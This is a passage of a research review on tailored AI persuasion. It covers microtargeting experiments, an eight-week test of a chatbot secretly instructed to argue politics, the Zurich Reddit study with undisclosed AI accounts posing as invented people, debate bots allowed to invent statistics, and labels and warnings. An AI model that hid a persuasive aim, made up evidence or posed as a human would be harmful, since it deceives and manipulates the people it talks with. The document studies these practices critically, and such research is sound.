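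It isn't clear how the traits helped. GPT-4's writing had much the same tone, pronouns and reading difficulty whether or not it was given them. Salvi and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 raised different issues when it knew the traits. In the single messages tested by Argyle and colleagues, tailoring mainly changed the presentation and didn't clearly help. Perhaps tailoring works only when it leads a model to make a different argument.

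Human debaters were no more persuasive when they knew their opponents' traits. They had only a few minutes to read the information, decide how to use it and type their arguments, so people with more time might do better.

### The largest tests

Hackenburg and colleagues tested three ways of tailoring in the *Science* experiments. In the simplest, the model's prompt included the person's starting opinion, on a scale from 0 to 100, and their written explanation of it.

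The other two methods used this information in training. One trained models to imitate persuasive conversations, about half of which included personal information. The other used a reward model to choose among the persuader's draft replies, and this model could take the person's information into account. In both methods, the information consisted of the person's opinion and explanation, plus their age, gender, education, ideology, party, political knowledge, trust in AI, confidence in the opinion and how important the issue was to them.

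The table shows how many points more persuasive the models were with personal information than without it.

| Experiment | Models | Training to persuade | Gain | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, opening conversation | Open models with basic chat training | None | 0.06 | −0.54 to 0.66 |
| First, opening conversation | Models with their developers' training | None | −0.06 | −0.77 to 0.65 |
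| First, second conversation | GPT-4o | None | 0.62 | 0.23 to 1.01 |
| Second | Llama | None | 0.25 | −0.43 to 0.93 |
| Second | Llama | Imitation | 0.02 | −0.81 to 0.85 |
| Second | Llama | Reward model | 0.89 | 0.02 to 1.77 |
| Second | Llama | Both | 0.94 | 0.06 to 1.81 |
| Second | Commercial models | None | −0.20 | −1.55 to 1.16 |
| Second | Commercial models | Reward model | 0.78 | −0.60 to 2.17 |
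| Third | Commercial models | None | 0.77 | 0.12 to 1.42 |
| Third | Commercial models | Reward model | 0.35 | −0.32 to 1.01 |

Personal information increased the models' persuasive effect by an average of 0.43 points, with a range of 0.22 to 0.64. Without it, the models moved people by 8.5 points, so tailoring made them about 5% more persuasive. The average gain is very unlikely to be due to chance, but none of the eleven estimates reached a full point.

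Reward models seemed to help the Llama models use personal information, possibly because reward models are trained on real people's responses, which ordinary models lack. But in the third experiment, the commercial models gained less from tailoring with a reward model than without one.

People could also explain their views during the conversation, so even the models given no personal information soon had some. The experiments therefore measured the benefit of having information about someone in advance, not the benefit of responding to what that person says.

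The election experiments by Lin and colleagues in *Nature* show how easily a study can overstate the effect of tailoring. According to the summary in *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026), every persuasive chatbot in three of the experiments tailored its answers to participants' stated political preferences. When the researchers later analysed which strategies went with larger changes in opinion, tailoring appeared to be the most effective. But a fourth experiment included a group whose chatbot did not tailor its answers, and the groups did not differ significantly.

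The strategy analysis couldn't show cause and effect because the strategies weren't randomly assigned. People who are open to changing their minds may say more about themselves, which gives the chatbot more to tailor its answers to. Tailoring would then correlate with persuasion even if it had no effect. *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on the experiments, reports that the analysis covered 27 strategies and that supplying factual information was also one of the strongest predictors of success.

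### Adding conversation or invented statistics

Argyle and colleagues expected a conversation with a well-informed chatbot to persuade people more than any single message would. They predicted that a generic message would be the least persuasive, followed by a tailored message, then a conversation in which GPT-4 argued its case, and that a motivational interview would be the most persuasive.

The results didn't follow this order. In both kinds of conversation, GPT-4 was given the person's age, gender, race, religion, marital status, income, occupation, education, location, party and ideology. Neither kind was clearly more persuasive than a generic message written without these details. The motivational interview was often the least persuasive approach, and on immigration it had no clear effect on people's views.

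GPT-4 had the person's traits in every conversation, so the experiments can't isolate the effect of tailoring a chat. They do suggest that conversation and tailoring together add little to a good generic message, at least over six turns. The researchers also looked separately at people who started out liberal, conservative or neutral, and found no approach clearly better than the others in any group. However, some groups had only about 50 people per approach, far too few to detect a modest difference.

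Timm and colleagues tested the use of personal traits together with false evidence. Their 33 participants each took part in four debates with GPT-4o-mini and read two written arguments, on topics such as space tourism and internet access. Unlike in Salvi's experiment, people defended the side they already favoured. The traits were age, gender, profession, education, the country where the person had lived longest, and the Big Five personality traits. In some debates, the prompt allowed the model to make up statistics and sources. The table shows how many people moved toward the opposing side, and the average shift on a 7-point scale.

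| Format | People who moved | Average shift |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written argument | 32.1% | 0.83 |
| Model-written argument | 45.9% | 0.72 |
| Debate with a basic prompt | 42.7% | 0.78 |
| Debate with invented statistics | 43.5% | 0.82 |
| Debate with traits | 34.0% | 0.48 |
| Debate with traits and invented statistics | 51.0% | 1.15 |

Traits alone seemed to make the model less persuasive. Timm and colleagues noticed that the model used much of its space to express sympathy and restate people's opinions, which left less room for arguments. But the margin of error on each percentage is about 17 points either way, so any of these differences could be due to chance.

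In the debates with both traits and statistics, three copies of the model also discussed each reply privately before sending it. In one debate about social media, the first copy described the participant as a teacher with a master's degree who valued individual expression. The second supplied an invented survey in which 62% of users thought content moderation led to healthier discussion. The third used both to write the reply. This planning may be why this version did better, but the experiment didn't test planning alone. In the *Science* experiments, instructing a model to make things up didn't make it more persuasive.

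### Traits and stated reasons

Traits can be a poor guide to someone's reasons. Suppose a woman opposes a new bus lane because she thinks it will delay ambulances. Her age and party wouldn't reveal this, so a chatbot relying on them might argue about pollution or the cost of parking. Once she mentions ambulances, a chatbot can reply that ambulances are allowed to use the lane, even if it knows nothing about her traits.

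In the conspiracy-belief experiments by Thomas Costello and colleagues (2024), people described in their own words a theory they believed, and the chatbot tailored its arguments to that description. The conversations produced a lasting fall in belief. But as Yazan and colleagues point out, every persuasive conversation in the study was tailored. The experiments therefore don't show how much of the effect came from tailoring.

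Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, compared two ways for a chatbot to tailor a fact-checking conversation. Before the 2024 US election, they recruited 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 election. Each participant described a claim, and the chatbot checked its facts, tailoring its case either to the information in the claim or to the participant's values.

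Both versions reduced people's confidence in their claims more than an unrelated conversation or a plain statement that the claim was false did. The two versions' effects did not differ significantly. People with the strongest beliefs about fraud changed the most, although they also had the most room to change.

Both versions of the chatbot responded to the person's own claim, so the result suggests only that once a chatbot does that, it matters little whether it appeals to information or values. It doesn't show that tailoring to values is useless. To measure how much answering someone's specific claim helps, researchers would need another version that presents the best general evidence against claims of election fraud without asking what the person believes.

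In the first of the *Science* experiments, the chatbot received each person's starting opinion and written reasons, but no demographics. This information had no detectable effect on persuasion in the first conversation and added 0.6 points in the second. Having someone's reasons beforehand may be of little use when the chatbot is about to hear them anyway.

### Personal references and warmth

Some chatbots refer to a person's background openly. Yazan and colleagues tested this with 407 people in the UK and an assistant based on GPT-5.4. They invented a city planning a flood barrier, so that nobody would already have an opinion about it. Participants read an expert recommendation to set aside money for the project's risks, decided whether to approve the recommendation, and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100. They then talked to an assistant that argued the experts had exaggerated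 the risks.

The assistant used the same arguments with everyone. In half of the conversations, it said it would explain the arguments using the person's job, studies or hobbies, and then used suitable analogies. The researchers also varied its warmth. The warm version praised people's questions and used emojis.

The plain assistant, with neither personal references nor warmth, lowered people's confidence in the experts the most. Adding either personal references or warmth alone made the assistant about 7 points less persuasive. Adding both made it only 3.6 points less persuasive, a difference that could be due to chance. Yazan and colleagues suggest that remarks about someone's hobbies fit a friendly assistant but seem odd coming from a neutral one.

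Personal references also made the replies about 21 words longer without adding evidence. When the researchers adjusted for length and reading difficulty, the separate effects of personal references and warmth were no longer significant. Neither feature had a detectable effect on decisions. With each assistant, between 54% and 60% of the people who had first approved the budget rejected it after the conversation.

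The arguments were fixed, so the experiment tested only a change in how they were presented. A chatbot that used someone's job to choose a different argument might have done better. An engineer might care about how reliable the sensors are, and a nurse about the hospital services that the money could pay for instead.

A campaign could also tailor the voice of an AI caller. *The sound of persuasion* describes an experiment in which AI agents spoke by phone with 4,300 people and tried to change their views on a political topic. All the agents used the same prompt, but the researchers randomly gave each one a male or female voice. This design can show whether one voice is more persuasive, but matching voices to voters would help only if different people responded best to different voices.

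### Adapting to heart rate and pupil size

A chatbot may also receive information that people don't know they are giving. In *Sensed but Not Told*, 24 people wore a virtual-reality headset and each had four spoken conversations with a chatbot based on GPT-4 Turbo. They chose topics they had a clear opinion on, and the chatbot argued against their opinions. In two of the conversations, the chatbot received measurements of their heart rate and pupil size. The researchers told participants this only after the second conversation.

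Before people knew about the measurements, they rated the chatbot's persuasiveness 3.75 out of 7 when it had the measurements and 2.33 when it didn't. Across all the conversations, access to the measurements was associated with an extra shift of 0.57 points toward the chatbot's position, also on a 7-point scale. People moved toward that position in 53% of conversations with the measurements and 26% of those without.

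These effects are large, but they come from very few people, and the measurements may not have caused them. When the chatbot had the measurements, its prompt also told it to work out the person's state, choose a suitable tone and adapt its reply, and the researchers removed these instructions along with the measurements. The chatbot also asked fewer questions when it had the measurements (about 68% of its replies contained a question mark, compared with 92% without the measurements), so it may have been more persuasive simply because it spent more time arguing.

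An earlier test suggests that the measurements affected what the chatbot wrote. Judges saw signs that it was adapting to emotion in 99.6% of cases when it had both the measurements and an instruction to use them, but in only 15.1% when it had the instruction alone. This doesn't show that it read people's emotions correctly. Giving it somebody else's heart rate would be a good check, because if people found it just as persuasive, the benefit couldn't have come from knowing how they felt.

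After the researchers revealed the measurements, the difference in rated persuasiveness fell from 1.42 points to 0.33, which could be due to chance. Knowing about the measurements may have made people more suspicious. But the researchers always revealed them halfway through, so people may also have been getting tired or used to the chatbot.

### Does tailoring work better in short replies?

The experiments that found the largest gains from tailoring used very short texts. Salvi's prompt limited GPT-4 to one or two sentences at each stage of the debate, and the chatbot in *Sensed but Not Told* could write no more than two sentences at a time. The charity posts that raised more money when tailored were also short. Tailoring brought no clear gain in the 200-word messages by Hackenburg and Margetts or the 200-word replies in *Tailored Truths*. In the *Science* experiments, whose conversations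 had room for many claims, tailoring added less than half a point.

This pattern fits the idea that a longer generic text is likely to include an argument that suits the person anyway. But the experiments with short texts were also fairly small, so they may have exaggerated the gains.

Researchers could test this explanation by having the same model debate people with and without information about their traits, and with and without a strict word limit. If the explanation is right, the information should help much more when the limit applies.

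### Repeated conversations

Most of these experiments involved one short conversation, but many people talk every day to the same chatbot, which may have access to what they said before. In *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) asked 992 people to discuss relationship problems with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. The chatbot had summaries of earlier conversations for one group, a description of each person based on a long questionnaire for another, and no personal information for a third.

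Repeated use had a larger effect than tailoring on how competent, useful and close to them people found the chatbot. Without the third group, a study could easily have credited tailoring with changes that happened anyway. Tailoring did affect how people shared information and sought advice, and the effects depended on whether the chatbot used a questionnaire or its memory of past conversations.

Akbulut and colleagues also describe an earlier trial by Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues, in which access to past conversations didn't make a chatbot more appealing but did make people more likely to see it as a friend rather than a tool. A chatbot that seems like a friend might change people's minds more easily, or people might tell it more about what they care about. The DeepMind study can't show whether either happens, because the chatbot was giving advice rather than arguing for a position, and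 five days may be too short for either effect to develop.

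## What happens outside paid experiments?

In most persuasion experiments, researchers pay people to read an argument or talk to a chatbot. In ordinary life, people can delete the text, scroll past the advertisement, or ask the chatbot about dinner instead. A persuader's effect on a whole audience therefore depends on two numbers:

average effect = share of people who receive the message × average effect on those who receive it

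If a conversation moves people by 10 points but only one person in fifty agrees to have it, the audience moves by 0.2 points on average. Nearly everyone in a paid experiment receives the message, so the results show how much it moves the people who receive it, but not how many people would receive it outside the experiment.

### An eight-week test of covert persuasion

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested a chatbot that people used for everyday tasks and that also tried to change their political views. They built a platform much like ChatGPT, with web search, voice and file uploads, and ran it on DeepSeek V3.2 or Claude Sonnet 5. They emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled.

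Participants spent four weeks getting used to the platform. The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups for the next eight weeks:

- 1,422 used a chatbot with a hidden instruction to argue against their existing view on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone with no conditions attached
- 1,106 used the ordinary chatbot
- 632 used the ordinary chatbot and then, at the end, had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

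The model's hidden instruction was to wait for a natural opening, such as a question about jobs, taxes or automation, and then add one or two sentences of argument, at most once per conversation. Participants were still paid, receiving $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations, but they could talk about whatever they liked. They knew that they might encounter persuasive information.

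The table shows how far each approach moved people toward the side the chatbot argued.

| Measure | Eight weeks of hidden arguments | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Points on a 5-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Position on a $1,500 monthly payment (percentage points) | 1 | 21 |

One open conversation had about ten times the effect of eight weeks of hidden arguments. The effect of the hidden arguments was barely statistically significant, and the 1-point change on the monthly payment could easily be zero. Seven weekly surveys detected no effect and no sign that one was building up.

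The comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap because Velez and colleagues measured the open conversation's effect immediately, whereas many people in the other group had last seen an argument about basic income days or weeks earlier. The researchers had planned another survey four weeks later to see how well each effect lasted, but they cancelled it because the hidden arguments had so little effect.

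### Why the hidden arguments did so little

Most people rarely raised topics that let the chatbot bring up basic income. It mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and after five weeks only a third of the group had seen a mention. The researchers had expected nearly everyone to see one. They then added an economic news story and some suggested economic topics to the platform for all three groups, which raised the share to 60% by the end. They estimate that reaching that level without these additions would have taken another 11 weeks.

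They had also chosen a subject that comes up unusually often. Economic problems appeared in 1.8% of conversations and everyday questions about money and work in 4.5%, compared with 0.3% for immigration and 0.04% for abortion.

But low exposure explains only part of the result. Some mentions were too balanced to count as arguments, and the hidden instruction raised the share of people who saw at least one argument by 51 percentage points. If those arguments had been as persuasive as the open conversation, the group would have moved by about 0.18 standard deviations (0.51 × 0.36). It moved by 0.034, which implies an effect of about 0.07 on the people who saw an argument. Low exposure therefore roughly halved the effect, and weaker arguments reduced what remained by about four-fifths.

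The arguments were weak partly because they were short. In a typical conversation that mentioned basic income, the sentences about it totaled 54 words, while the chatbot wrote 212 words in the open conversation. Seeing more of these arguments didn't seem to increase their effect. The third of participants whose earlier chats had offered the most openings had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as the bottom third, but their opinions shifted no more.

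The models themselves were persuasive enough in a separate paid experiment, where a single conversation about basic income moved people's views by 0.56 standard deviations with DeepSeek and 0.82 with Claude. A hidden instruction could also work when the researchers supplied the topic. Before the main experiment, they paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, and for half the participants they secretly instructed it to argue that social media is good for mental health. These participants' views moved by 0.17 standard deviations compared with those of participants who talked to a balanced chatbot. The effect fell to about 0.10 after three weeks and almost nothing after nine.

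A company could make its chatbot argue harder or more often, but more users would notice. Even with the restrained version, people were slightly more likely to say that the platform was biased or trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. They didn't use it noticeably less during the study, but the researchers were paying them to continue.

The experiment tested one way to persuade people, on one issue that few Americans feel strongly about. It provides little evidence about campaigns that openly text voters, AI-written letters and advertisements, or models trained specifically to persuade. It also didn't measure the benefit of tailoring, because the researchers used each person's opinion to choose which side the chatbot argued, but didn't use their age, religion or other traits to choose its arguments.

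### The Reddit experiment

Researchers at the University of Zurich avoided the problem of attention by replying to people who had asked for counterarguments on Reddit's Change My View forum. Users there give a "delta" to replies that change their view. According to the researchers' draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), they commented on 1,061 posts between November 2024 and March 2025, from accounts that didn't disclose that the comments were written by AI.

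The researchers randomly assigned each post to one of three methods. For generic replies, the models saw only the post. For personalised replies, another model first guessed the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation from up to 100 of their earlier posts and comments. For the third method, the researchers trained GPT-4o on comments that had earned deltas, so that its replies would suit the forum.

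The software produced 16 candidate replies to each post, and a model acting as judge picked the best in a knockout tournament. A researcher reviewed each comment for harmful content. Comments usually appeared about 15 minutes after the post. The table shows how often they earned a delta.

| Comments | Success rate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised | 18% | 13–25% |
| Generic | 17% | 12–23% |
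| Trained on successful comments | 9% | 5–14% |
| Human | 3% | 2–3% |

Knowing people's traits made almost no difference. However, the results cover 478 posts, or roughly 160 per method, so the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 12 percentage points or more between personalised and generic replies. It can't rule out a smaller but still useful benefit from tailoring.

The models' large lead over humans is also hard to interpret. People choose which posts to answer and may write their replies quickly, while each AI comment had been selected over 15 others. The researchers also excluded more than half of the posts they had commented on because users later deleted them. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* gives a larger count of 1,783 comments and 137 deltas, a success rate of about 8%. That count may include deleted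 posts and follow-up replies.

The moderators found accounts that posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). These false identities are an ethical problem, and they also make the results harder to use, because some people may have changed their minds in response to an invented life story.

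The researchers hadn't asked users or moderators for permission, and they had broken the forum's rule against AI-generated comments. They apologised for breaking the rule but said revealing the use of AI would have made the study impossible, and that the subject was important enough to justify it. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called it "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". Sara Gilbert, who directs research at a Cornell University lab, worried that the forum's users would no longer trust that they were talking to people.

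Swissinfo reports that a university ethics committee considered the plan in April 2024, and that it was the only one of the four studies under review to involve AI bots. *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person*, an article in the University of Melbourne's Pursuit, says the committee had approved arguments based on values and the researchers then went beyond that.

The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning. At first, it defended the project's value and said the risks were too small to justify suppressing the results. Reddit's chief legal officer then called the experiment "improper and highly unethical", and the company considered legal action, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* (2025) reports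 that the university announced an investigation and said the researchers had decided not to publish.

### What it costs to persuade a voter

A campaign also has to pay for people's attention. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, estimated whether chatbots or video advertisements persuade voters more cheaply, using this calculation:

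cost per persuaded voter = cost of reaching one person ÷ increase in the probability that they support the policy

In two initial paid experiments with 10,417 people, conversations with Claude models were about as persuasive as videos. In the experiment on college tuition for unauthorised immigrants, both raised support by about 13 percentage points immediately and 5 points about a month later.

For advertisements, they used a price of 5 cents per view for YouTube videos that people can't skip, based on what campaign professionals had paid in 2024. They assumed that an advertisement would keep only 1% of its experimental effect, since people at home may look away. An effect of five percentage points would then shrink to 0.05 points, or one persuaded voter per 2,000 views, which comes to $100 per persuaded voter.

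To find out what chatbot conversations cost, they recruited people in three ways.

| Recruitment | Cost per conversation | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|
| Advertisements on Meta's platforms | $3.68 | $74 |
| The same, with a $1 reward | $2.64 | $53 |
| Prolific, a paid survey site | $2.39 | $48 |

The version published in 2026 gives a range of $48 to $75, according to Hedrih (2026), in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?*.

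These figures don't show that chatbots are cheaper, because Chen and colleagues assumed that chatbots would keep 100% of their experimental effect and advertisements just 1%. That 1% was the lowest estimate from 12 experts, whose median was 14%. At 14%, advertisements would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, far less than any of the chatbots. Even at about 2%, they would match the cheapest chatbot. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they may have overestimated the chatbots' effect, partly because people recruited through Prolific engaged with the chatbot more than those recruited through Meta. Also, a "persuaded" voter is someone who supports a policy in a survey, which may not change their vote.

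Advertisements reach more people because viewers don't have to agree to anything. A month-long YouTube campaign could reach about 42 million people and, at the 1% rate, persuade 21,000 of them. Prolific had about 110,000 active users in the US, so talking to all of them would persuade about 5,500. On Meta, 8,253 people saw the advertisement offering $1, and only 73 of them sent the chatbot at least two messages.

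If that rate held across 130 million adults, the chatbot would have about 1.1 million such conversations and persuade 57,000 people. That is more than the YouTube campaign persuaded, but the advertisement would have to reach about half the adults in the country. People may also be more willing to click on an invitation from a university than on one from a political campaign.

### Campaigns and influence operations

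Several campaigns tried chatbots in the 2026 US midterms. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate in West Virginia who was "personally pretty against AI" but used it to text voters. The campaigns gave the chatbots approved material and instructions for engaging voters. The chatbots recorded what people cared about and sometimes tried to change their minds.

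A Republican strategist told NPR that a person nearly always writes and sends the first text, and a chatbot takes over if the voter replies. Convos, a company that sells such a service, worked with ten campaigns in 2025 and about fifty by July 2026. It is hard to know how many campaigns use these services because many clients don't want to say that they do.

Another supplier, Vector Political, told NPR that it had sent 2.5 million texts that year and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, about one for every hundred texts. It said that 5% to 10% of people reply, and that 10% to 20% of those who reply exchange ten or more texts. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports a lower reply rate for one campaign, which heard back from only 1.7% of the voters it texted.

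If a campaign with that reply rate texts 100,000 people, about 1,700 will reply. If talking to the chatbot raises the probability of support by 5 percentage points, as Chen and colleagues assumed, the campaign gains 85 supporters. If it works only on the fifth of repliers who talk longest, the campaign gains 17.

These reports are good evidence that campaigns use chatbots, but not that the chatbots change votes. People who already support a candidate may be the most willing to chat with that candidate's bot. To measure the effect, a campaign would need a randomised control group and a survey of everyone in both groups, including people who never replied to the bot.

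Tadepalli takes election results as a sign that AI-generated advertisements didn't work. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on them, and Republicans accounted for about 90% of this, yet the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. This evidence is weak because many other things affect an election, and Republicans might have done even worse without the advertisements. The spending is also poor evidence about tailored arguments, since an AI-generated advertisement may have AI-made pictures but the same script for everyone.

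Foreign governments and covert groups also use language models. Since 2024, OpenAI has reported on influence operations run from Russia, China and Iran that used ChatGPT. Tadepalli writes that none of the five operations in the first report scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far they had spread. Many used ChatGPT to reply to their own posts because nobody else was replying. Tadepalli also mentions hundreds of fake accounts that argued for letting Nvidia sell chips to China.

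The Zurich researchers profiled their targets, but Tadepalli doesn't describe any operation that did. The examples show that people use language models for covert propaganda, but not that they use them to tailor arguments to individuals. The examples may also make such operations look less effective than they are, because undetected operations don't appear in reports.

### Does the struggle for attention limit the harm?

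In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) argues that getting someone's attention is much harder than being persuasive. Tadepalli agrees, noting that people in experiments have volunteered to read long, detailed messages and may not hold their opinions very strongly. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) adds that most people will probably keep following little political news, however much of it AI can produce.

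Velez and colleagues cite figures showing that in one week of September 2026, about 0.51% of US conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, and only about 0.01% included a request for a voting recommendation.

But a small share of a huge audience can still be a lot of people. Six of the best-known chatbots had an estimated 121 million daily users combined in March 2025, according to Chen and colleagues, and many more people use chatbots now. If each user had one conversation a day and 0.51% of the conversations were about elections, there would be over 600,000 election conversations a day. Users raise the subject themselves in these conversations, so they are already paying attention. Velez and colleagues reply that people who discuss politics with a chatbot are probably the most politically engaged, and so among the hardest to persuade.

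Small effects can also matter in a close election, as Simchon and colleagues argued. A company that wanted a particular result would push all its users in one direction, instead of arguing against each person's existing view. If it shifted 10 million voters by 1 percentage point, 100,000 people would change sides. But the 1-point estimate from the eight-week experiment is very uncertain, and opinions on candidates or abortion would probably be harder to move than opinions on basic income.

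Getting attention is therefore much harder for some persuaders than for others. A fake account with no followers has to attract every reader. A party with millions of phone numbers can at least get people to read the first sentence of a text, and a chatbot company already has users who come back every day.

AI could also get better at attracting attention. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, doubts that today's models out-persuade professionals in the real world, and counts capturing attention and building relationships as persuasive skills. Paid experiments that guarantee people's attention can't measure how well a model captures it.

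Tailoring might be more useful for getting people to reply than in the argument itself. A nurse might ignore a generic text about health policy but answer one about staffing on her ward, even if the conversations that followed would be equally persuasive. A campaign could test this by randomly sending some voters a tailored opening text and others a generic one, with the same chatbot handling all the replies.

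## When does targeting become manipulation, and what protects people from it?

Tailoring an argument isn't manipulative in itself. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) defines rational persuasion as trying to change someone's beliefs or behaviour with relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. It defines manipulation as misrepresenting information or exploiting people's biases and mental shortcuts, in ways likely to weaken their ability to decide for themselves.

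Philosophers often define manipulation as intentional, which makes the definition hard to apply to a language model. El-Sayed and colleagues' definition depends on how a text is likely to affect its reader, so it can cover a text that misleads even if nobody intended it to.

They also separate the harm of the process from the harm of the outcome. Manipulating someone into eating well undermines their autonomy even if they end up healthier. Rational persuasion avoids this harm but can still turn out badly, for instance if good arguments persuade someone to cook a nutritious meal for a child who is allergic to an ingredient.

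Much persuasion mixes rational argument with manipulation. A fitness coach might cite the proven benefits of exercise and also shame a client about their body. An appeal to emotion can also be rational if the emotion is relevant to the decision.

### Four cases

Suppose a company uses a language model to sell a heat pump to a retired woman.

The model might use true reasons that matter to her. She has mentioned that she is home all day, so it writes that a heat pump keeps rooms at a steady temperature. This is rational persuasion, even though a commuter would get a different letter. El-Sayed and colleagues rank personalisation as the least risky of the six persuasive mechanisms they examine. In their example, someone promoting train travel mentions speed to people in a hurry and emissions to people who worry about their carbon footprint.

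The model might also choose true reasons to hide others. Suppose the company knows that her house is badly insulated and that a heat pump would probably raise her bills. Its letter quotes customers whose bills fell and doesn't mention insulation. Every sentence is true, but the letter is manipulative because it draws her attention away from the fact she most needs. The boundary is hard to draw, since every short text leaves something out. A reasonable test is whether the persuader has left out something it knows would probably change the reader's mind. Information about the reader makes this manipulation easier because it shows the persuader which facts to hide.

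In another version, the company buys her shopping history and the model infers that she has a heart condition. The letter tells her, truthfully, that cold homes are dangerous for people with heart disease. This is a good reason to improve her heating, so the argument may be rational persuasion. The main wrong is that the company inferred something private without her consent, as the Zurich researchers did with Reddit users. She also can't tell why she received this letter. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025), in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, describe this as an imbalance of information, in which companies know a lot about people who don't know what the companies know.

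Finally, the model might work out that she is afraid of fire and tell her that boilers like hers often explode, which is false. This is clearly manipulation, because it deceives her and exploits her fear. Tailoring makes it worse because it lets the model choose the lie she is most likely to believe. Fear alone doesn't make a message manipulative, though. If her boiler were leaking carbon monoxide, a letter warning her about it might frighten her, but it could also save her life.

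A company could also send a false claim by accident, and people are bad at noticing when a chatbot gets its facts wrong.

### The case for tailoring

Good advice often has to suit the person receiving it. A doctor tailors an argument when telling a patient with a history of burnout to take a break from work, and so does a health service that explains a diet in words the patient understands. El-Sayed and colleagues cite nutrition education research in which advice fitted to people's habits, needs and beliefs had clear advantages over generic advice. They even treat arguing in a language or technical vocabulary that the audience can't follow as manipulation disguised as reason.

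Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues make a similar argument about political targeting. Their example is a 20-year-old who ignores the news but sees an advertisement about university funding on social media, which leads her to find out more about the party. Targeting can also let parties raise subjects that matter to only a few voters and that a national campaign would usually leave out.

The main worry is that groups will stop hearing the same public arguments. Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues imagine a politician who promises unemployed people higher benefits and tells people who want lower taxes that benefits will stop after a year. Both promises could be in the same programme, so the politician hasn't technically lied. But neither group knows about the other promise, and opponents can't challenge an advertisement they never see. Voters may also think their issue is a priority for the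 party when it is the first thing the party would give up in coalition talks. After the election, it is unclear which policies the winner has a mandate for.

A party could also target its opponents' supporters with messages that discourage them from voting, or ignore groups that it doesn't expect to vote.

Tailored arguments can cause these harms even if they are no more persuasive than generic ones. For example, public debate suffers if every voter reads a different case for the same candidate. But this harm is mostly a prediction, and Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues themselves warn against exaggerating it, partly because people also get political news from other sources. Tailoring only the opening of a leaflet does much less damage than tailoring its promises.

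### Labels that disclose AI authorship

The simplest protection is a label that tells people they are reading or talking to an AI, but these labels seem to have almost no effect on persuasion.

In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans a message written by GPT-4o about one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some readers that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and showed the rest no label. The messages moved people by 9.7 points on average. People who saw the AI label moved 0.1 points further than people who saw no label (range −1.7 to 2.0), although nearly 95% of them believed the label. Only older people seemed to react worse to the AI label than to the human one.

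The survey by Noels and colleagues describes an experiment in which people rated arguments as significantly less persuasive when a label attributed them to an AI. This finding is about how persuasive people judged the arguments to be, not whether the arguments changed their opinions.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested labels in chatbot conversations. In July 2026, 1,500 UK adults talked to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies using the facts-and-evidence prompt from the *Science* experiments. One group saw no notice. Another saw a card before the chat and a permanent banner during it, both saying they were talking to an AI. For the third group, the card and banner also said that the chatbot had instructions to change their opinion. Their card named the position the chatbot would argue for and quoted its instructions, including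 the one to hide its aim.

| Notice | Average shift toward the chatbot's position (points) |
|---|---|
| None | 12.6 |
| AI label | 13.1 |
| AI label and statement of intent | 6.3 |

At least 98% of people in every group, including those who saw no notice, said they had talked to an AI, so the AI label gave almost all of them no new information. But this can't fully explain why labels fail. In Gallegos and colleagues' experiment, the AI label made no difference even though 39% of readers without a label thought a person had written the message and many others were unsure.

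### Warnings that someone is trying to persuade you

The statement of intent cut persuasion roughly in half. People who saw it argued back more in their heads and rated the chatbot as more manipulative, but they weren't significantly angrier. They also thought worse of the campaign behind the chatbot and supported stronger penalties against it.

Part of the effect may be that people don't like to admit a chatbot changed their opinion when they have just read that it was meant to. The notice also combined several pieces of information, so it isn't clear which one mattered. People may stop paying attention to it after seeing it many times. Most importantly, a campaign that wants to deceive people could misstate its chatbot's instructions in the notice.

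A general warning avoids that problem. Orchinik and Rand tested such a warning in two experiments, reported in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (September 2026). In the first, 1,992 Americans discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1, and in the second, 1,216 discussed one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5. Before the conversation, some participants read a short warning that people can prompt language models to persuade or manipulate, and that the models may emphasise one side of an issue.

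Warnings reduced the change in people's opinions by 48% (range 37% to 60%), an average of about 2 points on a 100-point scale. Also telling some participants in the second experiment which side the model would argue for gave no detectable extra protection.

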